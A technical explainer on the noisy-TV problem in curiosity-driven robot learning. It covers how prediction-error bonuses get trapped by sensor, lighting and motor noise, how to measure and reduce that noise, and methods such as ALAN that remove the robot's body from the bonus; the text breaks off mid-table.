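# The noisy-TV problem on physical robots: where the noise comes from and how to filter it out

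## How a curiosity bonus works and why unpredictable input traps it

The noisy-TV problem is a failure of exploration in machines that learn by trial and error. It arises when a robot or simulated agent receives a reward for encountering things it cannot predict. Most things become predictable with practice and stop yielding reward. Static on a television screen never becomes predictable, so a robot that maximises this reward can get stuck in front of the screen. The television comes from a thought experiment, but on a physical robot, camera noise, a flickering lamp, a slipping gripper or the robot's own arm crossing the camera's view can have the same effect.

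### The bonus and the forward model

In reinforcement learning, a program called the policy chooses the robot's actions, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time. A person normally defines the reward for a task, such as one point when the cup stands on the shelf. Robots rarely receive such rewards. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) gives the example of an arm that must complete a long sequence of actions before any reward arrives, so the training algorithm gets almost no guidance from random movement. A designer can give partial credit along the way, but *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) describes designing a well-shaped reward as a notoriously hard engineering problem, and the work must be repeated for each new task.

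A curiosity bonus is a reward the robot computes for itself, independent of any human-assigned task, for encountering things that are new or uncertain to its model. It can be the robot's only reward or be added to a task reward. When the two are combined, the total reward at each step is the task reward plus the bonus multiplied by a weight the designer chooses.

In the version most relevant here, the robot records its current observation and picks an action. A learned function called the forward model uses both to predict the next sensor reading. The robot carries out the action, reads its sensors and computes the prediction error, which is the distance between the prediction and the reading. The bonus is the square of that distance. Training then adjusts the forward model to reduce future errors, and adjusts the policy to favour actions that led to large errors. As the model learns to predict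 one part of the room, the bonus there shrinks towards zero, and the policy moves the robot to parts the model still predicts badly. Many systems compare features, a shorter list of numbers computed from the image, instead of raw pixels, because small irrelevant details can dominate a pixel error.

A curiosity bonus can let an agent learn a task it would otherwise never learn. In the same 2018 work, Burda and colleagues put a simulated agent in a maze of nine rooms with a single reward in the room farthest from the start. Agents trained on that reward alone did not find the goal in any trial, while agents that also received a curiosity bonus typically learned to reach it every time.

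### The noisy TV and its remote control

The curiosity bonus and its flaw were both described before the term "noisy TV" was used. In *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers*, Schmidhuber (1991) proposed rewarding a controller whenever its world model disagrees with reality. His *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991) pointed out that in a partly random environment, such a controller will concentrate on the inherently unpredictable parts, because the model keeps making errors there and the controller keeps getting rewarded, even though the model cannot improve. That paper doesn't mention a television, but his later *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007) describes an agent in front of a screen full of white noise. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and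 colleagues (2018) described the thought experiment under the name "noisy TV" and added that a coin flip would attract the agent just as well. Some authors call the problem a stochastic trap, a synonym also given in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field.

Burda and colleagues had not seen the noisy-TV problem in their video game experiments, so they created it by adding a television to a maze and giving the agent an extra action that switched to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents did learn to reach the goal consistently after long enough training. A robot can ignore an ordinary television by discarding all input that its actions do not affect, but this filter does not remove a television with a remote control, because the robot's actions change the picture.

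The second variant was still a problem in 2025, when Hou and colleagues tested it on MountainCar, a standard simulated task in which a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley. They call the first variant state noise and the second action-triggered noise. For the test, they added an action that froze the car and replaced its readings with random numbers. One of the bonuses they tested measured prediction error in inverse-dynamics features, an encoding trained to keep whatever helps identify the agent's own action. With that bonus, the agent visited 90.9% of the regions of the state space when the noisy action was absent and 12.8% when it was present.

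### What learning removes from the error and what it leaves

A short calculation shows why the reward does not run out. Take a single sensor reading, y, that follows a given observation and action. If the robot could repeat exactly the same situation many times, y would scatter around a true mean μ with some variance σ². The forward model outputs one number, f. Its error has two parts:

y − f = (μ − f) + (y − μ)

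Squaring this gives (μ − f)² + 2(μ − f)(y − μ) + (y − μ)². Now take the average over the repetitions. The middle term vanishes, because μ − f is fixed and y − μ averages to zero. The average of the last term is by definition the variance. So the expected bonus is

E[(y − f)²] = (μ − f)² + σ²

For an image the same equation holds for every pixel, and the bonus is the sum or the mean over pixels.

Training changes only f, which moves towards the mean when the loss is squared error. If f reaches the mean, the first term is zero. The second term is the noise floor, the variance that remains when everything controllable is held fixed. It does not depend on f, so it stays in the bonus even if the model is perfect.

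The two terms correspond to two kinds of uncertainty. The first is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and which more data would reduce. The second is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness that more data of the same kind cannot remove. The bonus should reward only the first, but the robot measures only their sum. In *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021) divide the first term further. They average over the different training sets a model might have seen, which splits the term into a bias (how far off the model is on average) and a variance (how much its prediction depends on the data it happened to get). They argue that an exploring agent should seek out variance, but the total error can be large even when the variance is small. A later section, "Separating noise from ignorance in the model's predictions",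 covers how to estimate the two uncertainties separately.

In practice the first term does not always fall to zero either. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, imagine a robot arm playing with a bunch of keys. The keys obey ordinary mechanics, but predicting the position of each one is so hard that the error would stay high and the arm could go on handling them indefinitely. The error can also stay high because the model is too small or the robot lacks a relevant sensor. A lamp on a timer, for example, is random to a robot with no clock. Whether something acts as a noisy TV therefore depends on the robot's model and sensors as well as the thing itself.

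Suppose the bonus is the squared prediction error, and a robot can look at either a flickering patch on the wall or an object beside it. The patch's brightness has noise of standard deviation 0.2, and the model already predicts its mean, so the patch gives an average bonus of 0.2² = 0.04 however long the robot looks at it. The object's readings are noise-free, and its squared error starts at 0.25 and would fall to 0.01 with practice. At first the object's bonus is about six times the patch's, so the policy correctly goes to the object. Once the object's error drops below 0.04, the patch gives the larger bonus. A policy that simply follows the larger bonus then switches to the patch, leaving the object's error near 0.04 when more practice would have reduced it to 0.01.

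### Only uneven noise attracts

If the noise of 0.04 is in the camera itself, it affects every view equally. The object then yields a bonus of 0.29 at first and 0.05 after practice, while a blank stretch of wall yields 0.04. The gap between object and wall is 0.25 at first and 0.01 later, the same as without noise. Noise that is equal everywhere just adds a constant to the bonus. With a discount factor γ, which weights later rewards less, this constant adds σ²/(1 − γ) to the expected return of every policy (4 points for γ = 0.99), so it doesn't favour any of them.

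The rule holds only if the robot can't control how long it collects the bonus. If an episode ends when the robot drops something or trips a safety stop, a constant bonus rewards it for prolonging the episode. Burda and colleagues observe that in the game Breakout, giving the agent one point for each step it survives is enough to produce a high score.

If the noise instead varies with where the robot looks or what it does, σ² depends on the observation and the action (statisticians call such noise heteroscedastic), and the policy can raise its reward by choosing noisy observations and actions. Pathak and colleagues showed this mechanism in 2019 with images of handwritten digits. An image of a 0 was always followed by another 0, while an image of a 1 was followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. After the forward model had converged, the reward based on prediction error was still higher for the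 1s.

That experiment had no policy that could act on the difference. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) adds one in a simulated 30-by-30 grid. Each cell in one half shows a fixed pattern of 200 black or white pixels, which the model can learn, while each cell in the other half shows a new random pattern on every visit. An agent rewarded for prediction error started on the border, and within a few thousand steps it was spending no time in the learnable half. After 35,000 steps, its model's average error on the learnable cells was 7.11, against 2.35 for an agent that moved at random. (The error here is distance, not squared distance, so its floor is a mean distance rather than a variance.) Guessing one half for every pixel would give an error of about 7.07, so the agent's model had learned almost nothing useful about the learnable half. The comparison shows that a curiosity bonus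 can be worse than none, although random movement does well here because an open grid lets the agent wander into the learnable half, which a robot in a cluttered room could not count on.

### Three places where randomness enters

Pathak and colleagues list three sources of randomness in an agent's interaction with its surroundings, and all three occur on an ordinary robot arm.

- Observations can be noisy, as with a television playing static. On a robot this includes grain in the camera image and flicker in the room's lighting.
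- The execution of an action can be noisy. The policy commands a movement, the gripper slips or the joint stops slightly short, and the same command leads to different positions.
- The outcome can be random even when the movement is exact, as when the agent flips a coin. A block pushed off the edge of a table comes close to this, since tiny differences in the push decide how it lands.

The right remedy depends on the source of the noise. Averaging several camera frames reduces grain in the image but does nothing about a slipping gripper. Slips and tumbling blocks are also like the remote-controlled television, because the robot's actions trigger them. The robot can produce them at will, wherever it is, so a filter that keeps only what the robot influences will keep them.

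### What is different on a robot

In the experiments above, the researchers added the noise themselves, so they could run the same test without it. An engineer cannot turn off all the noise in a physical robot's camera and motors. If the robot lingers at a window, the engineer cannot tell from the bonus alone whether the model is still learning from the view.

Some of the noise also travels with the robot. It can't leave behind its camera, its joints or the sight of its own arm the way an agent in a maze can walk away from a television. By the rule above, this noise would be harmless if it were the same everywhere, but it seldom is. Image noise changes with the light, and positioning error changes with speed and load, so the robot can find more noise by turning towards a dark corner or moving fast.

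Finally, a physical robot collects few samples. In 2018, Burda and colleagues tested random network distillation, a bonus of a different design, on video games, and most of their experiments used 1.97 billion frames each. A camera that delivers 30 frames a second would need about two years to collect as many. In 2019, Pathak and colleagues used a bonus based on disagreement among several forward models on a real robot arm, with fewer than 1,000 interactions. The maze agents that got past their television did so only after long training, and a robot can rarely train for that long.

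When readings are scarce, noise that is equally strong everywhere can still distort the bonus, because the constant it adds is only an average. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation 0.2, a single squared error varies around 0.04 with a standard deviation of about 0.057. The mean of 32 readings is still uncertain by 0.01, which is as large as the nearly mastered object's bonus without noise.

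## Measuring and reducing noise from sensors, lighting and motors

Some of what looks like noise on a robot has a regular cause. A lamp on mains electricity pulses in a fixed cycle, and a joint with loose gears stops in a slightly different place depending on which way it was turning. If the forward model receives the missing information, such as a few earlier frames or the direction of the last movement, it can predict these effects, and they stop adding to the bonus. The grain in a camera image is physically random, so no model can predict it and engineers can only reduce it. Before changing the bonus, it helps to know which sources of noise a particular robot has, how large each one is, and whether more information would make it predictable.

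### Cameras, touch sensors and joint encoders

Light reaches a camera pixel as separate photons that arrive at random moments. If a pixel collects N photons on average during an exposure, the count varies from frame to frame with a standard deviation of √N. That is 1% of the average for 10,000 photons and 10% for 100. The camera's electronics add more noise, which matters most in dim light. Gain, the factor by which the camera amplifies the signal, also amplifies the noise, so a camera with automatic gain makes the noise larger when it brightens a dark corner to a normal level.

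Most cameras also adjust their exposure time to keep the average brightness steady. When a dark gripper enters the view, the exposure lengthens and the whole image brightens, including parts where nothing moved. *Frame Rate, Not the Grid* (Wyton and Rehman, 2026), a study of video forensics, lists automatic exposure as one cause of brightness changes that are uniform within a frame but differ between frames. The adjustment follows a fixed rule, so it isn't random, but the model would need the exposure setting to predict it, and the image does not contain that setting. Because the robot can trigger the adjustment by moving its arm, the model cannot distinguish it from action-triggered noise.

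Depth cameras, which measure a distance for every pixel, have errors that vary strongly across the scene. Many of them compare two viewpoints and compute the distance from how far a point shifts between them. Distant points shift very little, so a small error in the shift becomes a large error in distance. *Influence of Depth Camera Noise Models on Respiration Estimation* (2024) gives the relation as

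σ_Z = (m / fb) · Z² · σ_p

Here Z is the distance, σ_p is the standard deviation of the measured shift, and m/fb is a constant of the camera. Doubling the distance quadruples the noise, so a camera with 1 mm of noise at half a metre has 16 mm at two metres.

Distance affects noise differently in different depth cameras. *Collaborative Large-Scale Dense 3D Reconstruction with Online Inter-Agent Pose Optimisation* (2018) reviews measurements of two Microsoft cameras. The noise of the Kinect v1 grew with the square of the distance. The accuracy of the Kinect v2, which times reflected light instead, stayed constant with distance but depended on the camera's temperature and the colours in the scene. *Enhancement of 3D Camera Synthetic Training Data with Noise Models* (2024) measured both cameras and also found that distance made little difference to the noise of the Kinect v2. *Noise Analysis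 and Modeling of the PMD Flexx2 Depth Camera* (2024) found that noise rose with distance when the surface was tilted by 15 degrees or more, and notes similar behaviour in the Intel RealSense D435, a common camera on research robots.

Depth cameras also make large errors at the borders of objects, where the light may come from both the object and the background. The 2024 work on respiration models this as strong extra noise along every edge. This is a problem for a curious robot because every object on the table has edges, so the noise floor is highest around the things the robot ought to explore.

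A joint encoder measures the angle of a joint in fixed steps. With 4,096 steps per turn, one step is 0.088°, or about 0.8 mm at the tip of a half-metre arm. When a joint rests near the border between two steps, the reading can flicker between them. The error grows when software computes speed from successive angles. At 100 readings a second, a single step looks like a speed of 8.8° per second.

Encoders also miss any movement beyond them, such as play in the gears or a slipping wheel. In *PyRobot*, Murali, Chen and colleagues (2019) commanded LoCoBot-Lite, a low-cost mobile robot, to drive two metres. With one controller, the robot stopped an average of 9 mm from its target according to the wheel readings, but 144 mm away according to a motion-capture system. The 144 mm error varied by only about 8 mm between trials, so a forward model with a camera could probably learn to predict most of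 it.

Touch sensors often measure how far a soft layer deforms. The layer changes with temperature and wear, and it takes time to recover after a contact, so each reading depends partly on earlier contacts. Including recent readings in the model's input can account for part of this effect, but not for the electrical noise in the signal.

### Mains lamps and the frame rate

A lamp on alternating current brightens twice in each mains cycle, once for each direction of the current, so it pulses at 100 Hz on a 50 Hz supply and 120 Hz on a 60 Hz supply. *Hypertemporal Imaging of NYC Grid Dynamics* (2016) lists incandescent, halogen and some LED lamps among those that pulse this way. Fluorescent lamps with modern electronic ballasts (the circuits that regulate the current) flicker at 5 to 40 kHz, so fast that an ordinary exposure averages over many pulses.

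A camera takes too few frames per second to record a 100 Hz pulse directly, so the pulse appears at a lower frequency, an effect called aliasing. Vatansever, Dirik and Memon (2019), in *Detecting the Presence of ENF Signal in Digital Videos*, give the apparent frequency as

f_a = |f_l − k · f_s|

where f_l is the frequency of the light, f_s is the frame rate and k is the whole number that brings the result below half the frame rate. For a 100 Hz lamp at 30 frames a second, k is 3 and the apparent frequency is 10 Hz. The lamp goes through three and a third pulses between frames, so each frame falls a third of a pulse later than the one before, and the pattern repeats every three frames. The same formula gives the other common cases:

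| Frames per second | 100 Hz light (50 Hz mains) | 120 Hz light (60 Hz mains) |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 4 Hz, repeats every 6 frames | steady |
| 25 | steady | 5 Hz, repeats every 5 frames |
| 29.97 | 10.09 Hz, repeats almost exactly every 3 frames | 0.12 Hz, one slow pulse in about 8 seconds |
| 30 | 10 Hz, repeats every 3 frames | steady |
| 50 | steady | 20 Hz, repeats every 5 frames |

A forward model that receives only the current frame cannot follow the 10 Hz pattern, because the frame shows how bright the light is but not whether it is about to brighten or dim. Suppose the pulse is a sine wave of amplitude A whose timing differs between recordings. With no frame, the best guess is the average brightness, and the expected squared error is A²/2. The current frame reduces that only to 3A²/8. If the model also receives the two previous frames, it can copy the oldest of the three, which is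 at the same point in the pulse as the next frame, so the flicker adds nothing to the error.

In practice, the repetition is not quite exact. Many cameras sold as 30 frames a second run at 29.97, which makes the copied value wrong by up to 6% of the amplitude. The mains frequency also varies as supply and demand change, although *Hypertemporal Imaging* reports a variation of only about 0.02 Hz in the US. Both effects are far smaller than the flicker, so the flicker is unpredictable only to a model without enough memory.

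Inexpensive cameras usually have a rolling shutter, which reads the image row by row. Each row records a different moment of the lamp's pulse, so bright and dark bands appear across the picture. If the camera takes 20 ms to read 480 rows, a 100 Hz lamp produces bands that repeat every 240 rows. At 30 frames a second, the bands shift by 80 rows from one frame to the next, and at 25 they stay in place. In principle, the model can predict the bands in the next frame from their position in the current one, but it has to learn to recognise faint bands against any background.

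Electronic displays also cause bands. *VDFP* (2026), a paper on removing them from video, explains that many OLED screens control their brightness by switching their pixels on and off, and that a shorter exposure makes the bands worse. A real television can therefore act as a noisy TV for a robot even while it shows a still picture.

Rooms with several lamps are harder to predict. In *Computational Imaging on the Electric Grid*, Sheinin, Schechner and Kutulakos (2017) used the flicker in images to identify the types of bulb in a scene. According to *flickering lights yield a trove of information*, an Optics & Photonics News article on that research, different types of lamp often pulse out of step and with differently shaped pulses. Two sides of a table can then brighten at different moments. Daylight and people's shadows also have causes, but the robot usually has no sensor for them. For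 *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, a paper on learned filters, Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022) filmed a robot arm among distractions that included changing light.

### Motors, gears and drift

When a motor reverses, it turns through the small gap between gear teeth before the arm moves. This effect, called backlash, makes the arm's final position depend on the direction it came from. Static friction keeps a joint in place until the motor's force passes a threshold, after which the joint may jump or stop short. The threshold changes with load, temperature and wear, which robots seldom measure. *A low-cost and lightweight 6 DoF bimanual arm* (2025), which presents a 3D-printed arm named ARMADA, describes gear backlash and friction as difficult to model. Still, part of the backlash is easy to predict if the robot stores its joint positions,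 because they show which direction the joint last moved.

Delay causes errors whenever the arm is moving. If the time between a command and the camera image varies by 10 ms and the hand moves at 150 mm per second, its position in the image varies by 1.5 mm. The cause is usually a busy computer or network, so precise time stamps on commands and images make much of this variation predictable. (In video games, researchers imitate unreliable execution by randomly repeating the previous action.)

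An arm also changes shape slightly as it warms up. *A Unified Calibration Framework for High-Accuracy Articulated Robot Kinematics* (2026) measured this on a KUKA KR30-3, an industrial arm with a two-metre reach. The researchers ran the arm for about five hours until its temperature settled, then recorded its position for about 14 hours. The position still drifted with room temperature.

That measurement followed ISO 9283, the standard test for how well an industrial arm repeats a movement. The tester commands the arm to visit several positions in turn, many times over, and measures where the tool stops. For each position, the tester averages the measured points and computes the distance of every point from that average. The pose repeatability is

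RP = l̄ + 3S

where l̄ is the mean of these distances and S is their standard deviation. If the errors are normally distributed and equally large in all directions, RP is about 3.6 times the standard deviation along one axis. A listed repeatability of 0.1 mm, which is typical for the commercial arms in many laboratories, therefore means a spread of about 0.03 mm per axis.

Researchers in robot learning often use cheap or experimental arms, which repeat their movements much less precisely. Murali and colleagues tested LoCoBot's arm in 2019, and two papers from 2025 report tests of ARMADA and the cable-driven arm of *D3-ARM*.

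| Arm | Test | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|
| KUKA KR30-3 (*A Unified Calibration Framework for High-Accuracy Articulated Robot Kinematics*) | laser tracker, after warm-up, slow drift subtracted | 0.015 mm (manufacturer's rating 0.06 mm) |
| LoCoBot (Murali and colleagues) | motion capture, 5 poses, 10 repeats | 0.33 to 0.58 mm |
| ARMADA (*A low-cost and lightweight 6 DoF bimanual arm*) | motion capture, 5 positions, 30 repeats | 2.63 mm on average |
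| D3-Arm (*D3-ARM*) | 5 positions, 30 repeats, no joint-angle feedback | 3.79 mm |

These figures probably understate the noise in free exploration. LoCoBot carried no load and always started from the same pose, so its joints approached the target from the same side each time and backlash hardly affected the measurements. Its repeatability was worst with the arm stretched out, and at the four target poses its vertical spread was 0.21 to 0.33 mm, compared with 0.07 to 0.14 mm horizontally. A bonus based on prediction error would therefore be slightly larger for stretching the arm.

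A single test may not give a stable figure. *Rethink Repeatable Measures of Robot Performance with Statistical Query* (2025) reports that three runs of a simplified ISO 9283 test, with one reference position, gave inconsistent results on a Unitree G1 humanoid.

### Contact with objects

An arm's repeatability does not include the variation that contact adds. *Let's Push Things Forward* (2019), a survey of robot pushing, reports that pushes still produce different results when the differences between them are too small for a robot's sensors and motors to resolve. In *Friction Variability in Planar Pushing Data*, Ma and Rodriguez (2018) had already traced much of this seemingly random variation to a missing measurement.

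Ma and Rodriguez analysed runs of 2,000 identical pushes in which an arm pushed a block 150 mm across a surface and then dragged it back. On polyurethane, the block's rotation varied with a standard deviation of 4.5°, and its final position along one axis varied by 11.4 mm. Friction on the surface depended on the direction of sliding, and the dragging did not restore the block's orientation. They fitted a curve that predicts the result from the starting orientation, leaving errors of 1.1° and 1.6 mm. The starting orientation thus accounts for about 94% of the variance in rotation and 98% in position, though these figures are somewhat too high because the curve was tested on the same pushes it was fitted to.

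The result was weaker on two harder plastics. On ABS, the spread in rotation fell only from 3.2° to 3.0°, and on Delrin it stayed at 1.3°. Ma and Rodriguez think wear is the likely cause, since the block had passed over the same places hundreds of times. A noise floor measured at the start of a long experiment may therefore be out of date by the end.

With some objects, better measurements would not help much. In the bunch of keys that Pathak and colleagues describe, each key knocks against several others, and a tiny difference in the grip grows with every collision. The uncertainty is epistemic because more data would reduce the error in principle, but a robot can't collect enough. Pathak and colleagues expect bonuses based on counting visits to each situation to have the same problem. The keys rarely fall into the same arrangement twice, so the robot would keep getting bonuses for new arrangements.

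### Measuring the noise floor

The curiosity bonus comes from the robot's own sensors, so the noise measurement should too. Three recordings are enough to separate the main sources:

1. The robot stands still with its motors on, under the normal lighting, and records all its sensors for several minutes. Any variation comes from the sensors and the light, plus whatever trembling the motors cause while holding the pose.
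2. The engineer covers the windows, switches to a steady lamp, fixes the camera's exposure and gain, and records again. The drop in variance is the share of the lighting and the automatic adjustments.
3. The robot carries out one command from one starting pose 20 to 50 times, the number of samples ISO 9283 recommends, and records its sensors each time after the arm has settled. The rise in variance over the still recording comes from the motors, or from the contact if the movement touches an object.

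The variances of independent sources add up, while their standard deviations do not. Suppose the camera's estimate of the gripper's position has a standard deviation of 0.3 mm when the robot is still and 0.5 mm over the repeated movements. The motors then contribute

√(0.5² − 0.3²) = √(0.25 − 0.09) = √0.16 = 0.4 mm

The subtraction works only if both recordings are made under the same lighting and the standard deviations are measured along one axis. It does not work with ISO 9283 repeatability figures, because those combine a mean with a standard deviation. With 30 repeats, the variance of 0.25 has a standard error of about 0.07, so the motors' share could easily be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.48 mm.

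The same arithmetic works for brightness. If a pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, varies by 0.037 under the room lamps and by 0.010 under a steady lamp, the lighting contributes about 0.036. The engineer should then check whether the variation repeats over time, because a regular flicker counts fully towards this variance even though a model with three frames of input could predict it.

Only uneven noise attracts the robot, so the measurements need to cover several poses and views. The still recording should be repeated for near and far surfaces, bright and dark corners, and any screens or windows. The repeated command should be tested at different speeds and from different directions. If the spread grows when the direction varies, the increase is mostly backlash, and adding joint history to the model's input should reduce it. Plotting the readings against time shows drift, which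 the KUKA study removed by subtracting a rolling average.

An external gauge helps distinguish motor errors from camera errors, and it doesn't have to be a laser tracker. *Design and Control of a Novel Six-Degree-of-Freedom Hybrid Robotic Arm* (2024) used a dial indicator, a mechanical gauge whose tip touches the arm, over 20 trials. In *Telerobotic Operation of Intensive Care Unit Ventilators* (2020), a robot tapped five places on a touch screen 50 times each. The screen's pixels were about 0.3 mm wide, which is fine enough for an arm like ARMADA but too coarse for one that returns to the same point within 0.1 mm.

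### From pixel noise to the bonus

Small errors in each pixel can add up to a large error over an image. Pathak and colleagues used camera images of 224 by 224 pixels on their robot arm in 2019. In a grey image of that size with brightness from 0 to 1, pixel noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 is hardly visible, at about 2.5 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. Even a perfect forward model would then have a squared error of 0.0001 per pixel on average, which adds up to 5.0 over 50,176 pixels.

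Suppose an object of 4 by 4 pixels moves and the model fails to predict it. If the object differs from the table by 0.4 in brightness, the prediction is wrong by 0.4 at each of the 16 pixels the object left and the 16 it now covers, so the squared errors add up to 32 × 0.16 = 5.1. With 60 cm of table in view, the object is about a centimetre wide. The grain in the image therefore adds as much to the bonus as a small nut moving unexpectedly.

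The nut's movement would still stand out if the noise level stayed constant. When pixels vary independently, their summed error is stable, with a standard deviation of only 0.03 here. But a view with twice the noise variance adds another 5.0 to the bonus, so turning the camera towards it raises the bonus as much as moving the nut does. Changes that affect all pixels together are a bigger problem. If automatic exposure brightens the whole image by 0.01, the error again rises by 5.0. A 100 Hz lamp with an amplitude of 0.05, filmed at 30 frames a second by a camera that exposes all rows at once, causes an error of about 47 in a model that takes one input frame. That is nine times the error from moving the nut.

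Shrinking the image helps with grain but not with flicker. Averaging each block of 4 by 4 pixels into one reduces the summed pixel noise from 5.0 to 0.02, while the nut still contributes 0.32 if it fits exactly into a block. The flicker falls to 2.9, still nine times the nut's contribution. Averaging also makes anything much smaller than a block harder to see.

### Repairs that robot studies have used

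The researchers in the KUKA study avoided backlash by approaching every pose from the same direction. This requires extra movement, and they warn that accuracy suffers wherever a robot cannot keep to one direction, which would include most free exploration. They also warmed up the arm before measuring, which took about five hours for the repeatability test.

The main repair was calibration, in which software corrects for the arm's real dimensions, its bending under load, its expansion with heat and the errors of its gears. It reduced the average position error from about 7.6 mm to 0.027 mm and required a laser tracker and 4,571 usable measurements. Calibration helps a curiosity bonus less than it helps accuracy, because a forward model can learn a constant error, which then adds nothing to the noise floor. Recalibration matters when the error changes, for example after a collision, or when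 software has to convert positions in the camera image into positions of the arm.

LoCoBot's software includes automatic camera calibration. Its pushing program moves the arm out of the camera's view before looking for objects, which avoids a problem covered in the next section. It also discards depth points beyond a set distance, where the noise is greatest. Murali and colleagues recommend a floor with a varied texture, because the robot's stereo depth camera works poorly on plain surfaces. These measures make every push slower and prevent the robot from seeing distant objects.

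None of these studies involved a curious robot, so they do not show how much such repairs change what a robot explores. Pathak and colleagues did run a curiosity bonus on a real arm. They kept their Kinect v2 in a fixed position and compared features from a pretrained image network instead of raw pixels. They did not report how noisy their camera and arm were, or whether they controlled exposure or lighting.

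### Repairs from ordinary engineering practice

The remaining repairs are standard in machine vision and motor control, and most take minutes to try:

- Fixing the exposure, gain and white balance stops the whole image from changing when the arm moves. Parts of the image become too dark or too bright if the daylight changes, so it works best in a room with blinds.
- An exposure of 10, 20 or 30 ms under 100 Hz light covers a whole number of pulses. Every frame and every row then collects the same amount of light, and both flicker and bands disappear. At 150 mm per second, a 20 ms exposure smears a moving hand over 3 mm.
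- Lamps on direct current or with high-frequency electronics remove the flicker at its source. They cost money and only help in rooms the engineer controls, and a robot trained under them may meet flicker for the first time elsewhere.
- A frame rate of 25 or 50 under 100 Hz light, or 30 under 120 Hz light, holds the flicker still. A rolling shutter leaves stationary bands, which creep slowly as the mains frequency wanders.
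- Three frames of input make 10 Hz flicker predictable but triple the amount of image data, and a larger input usually needs more training data. If the camera itself moves, the oldest frame shows a different view and copying it no longer works.
- Averaging three consecutive frames at 30 a second cancels the same flicker and cuts the variance of the pixel noise to a third. It also blurs movement over a tenth of a second.
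- Recent joint positions and commands add only a few numbers to the input and let the model account for backlash. Time stamps do the same for delay.

If the lamps and camera settings can't be changed, a filter can remove the mains frequency from the signal. *A Linear Comb Filter for Event Flicker Removal* (2022) did this for event cameras, which record changes in brightness at each pixel instead of whole frames. The filter took about 0.1 seconds to settle under a fluorescent lamp on 50 Hz mains. It would also suppress real movements that repeat at the same frequency, but few objects on a table move that way.

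Noise from contact needs physical remedies instead. Rubber on the gripper reduces slipping. An engineer can also keep the objects that cause the most noise off the table, but then the robot never learns to handle them.

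## Taking the robot's own body out of the bonus

The robot itself is the largest moving thing in most robots' camera images, and steady lamps and careful calibration don't change that. An arm's appearance depends mostly on its joint angles and the camera's position, so a perfect forward model could predict nearly all of it. Learned models are rarely that accurate, so the robot keeps getting a bonus for moving its arm without touching anything.

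### Why a predictable arm keeps earning a bonus

Size is the main reason. Take a camera image of 128 by 128 pixels, or 16,384 in all. An arm covers 30% of them, and the forward model's squared error is 0.01 at each, so it misses the brightness by about a tenth of the full range. A knife covers 0.5% of the image. When it moves unexpectedly, the squared error at each of its pixels is 0.25. The contributions to the bonus are

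arm: 0.30 × 16,384 × 0.01 ≈ 49

knife: 0.005 × 16,384 × 0.25 ≈ 20

The model's error per pixel is 25 times smaller on the arm than on the knife, yet the arm contributes more than twice as much to the bonus. The arm also contributes whenever it moves, while the knife does so only when something disturbs it. The knife would contribute more than the arm only if the error on the arm fell below about 0.004 per pixel.

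That takes a lot of data. If each joint of a seven-joint arm could take only ten positions, the arm would have ten million poses, and a short experiment covers a few thousand. An image model tends to predict a blurred arm in poses it has seldom seen. As with the bunch of keys, the robot may never collect enough data to remove this error. Changes in calibration also bring back errors that training had removed. With a lens that covers 60 degrees, a knock that turns the camera by one degree shifts the whole image by about two pixels.

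The prediction error on the arm also grows when the arm stretches across the view or comes close to the lens, so a policy can raise its reward by waving the arm in front of the camera. Inverse-dynamics features don't prevent this, because the arm's position is the best clue to which action the robot took.

Robots that plan from images had a similar problem even without a curiosity bonus. *Know Thyself* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2018 finding that the arm often accounts for most of the pixel difference between a predicted image and an image of the goal. The planner then matches the arm's position in the goal image and ignores the object the robot should move.

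### ALAN: a reward for changes outside the robot

In *ALAN*, Mendonca, Bahl and Pathak (2023) ran the most direct test on real hardware of removing the robot's body from a curiosity bonus. A Franka, a seven-joint research arm, explored two play kitchens, each about a metre wide, deep and high. The researchers studied six objects separately: a cabinet, a knife and a hanging pan in one kitchen, and a fridge, a top shelf and a pot in the other.

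The method starts with a segmentation model, a network that labels each pixel as robot or not robot. The researchers trained it on 200 images from both kitchens and used it to blank out the robot. They then compared two blanked images with the measure

c = f(‖m(x₁) − m(x₂)‖, ‖Ψ(m(x₁)) − Ψ(m(x₂))‖)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the images, m removes the robot, and Ψ extracts features with a pretrained network. The function f is a set of hand-written rules that blur away shadows and reflections, apply a threshold, and return a black-and-white image of the pixels that changed. The researchers shrank this image to 32 by 32 pixels. Comparing each frame with the attempt's first frame led to better exploration than comparing it with the previous one, probably because changes between neighbouring frames are too small to detect reliably.

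ALAN's world model, a forward model that works on a compressed code of the image, also learns to predict the change image. The robot uses these predictions for two rewards. One is the amount of change it expects to cause. The other is ensemble disagreement, which is high when several models predict different next change images. Because the change image leaves out the arm, uncertainty about the arm's appearance should add little to either reward.

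To choose its actions, the robot samples many action sequences, scores them in the world model, and samples again around the best ones. A policy trained on the attempts with the most change provides the starting point for this search. An object detector places the gripper near the chosen object before each attempt, so the robot doesn't spend its time moving through empty air. A person stepped in when an object had fallen out of reach or the robot was at risk.

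For each object, the robot first made 25 random attempts of 20 steps each. The full exploration phase took about 100 to 150 attempts per object, or at most 3,000 steps. The researchers compared ALAN with LEXA, a 2021 method that seeks out situations where its world model is uncertain, measuring that uncertainty over the whole image, including the arm. They gave LEXA the same world model architecture and starting positions. Two reduced versions of ALAN pursued only the amount of change, one using planning and the other using only the trained policy.

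A human operator counted how often each method did something meaningful during exploration, such as opening the fridge. ALAN matched or beat the others on five of the six objects, and LEXA never picked up the knife. For four objects, the researchers then gave the robot a picture of a goal, such as an open cabinet, and had it reuse its exploration data to reach that goal. These are the successes in ten trials:

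| Method | Cabinet | Knife | Fridge | Top shelf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEXA | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Change only, with planning | 7 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
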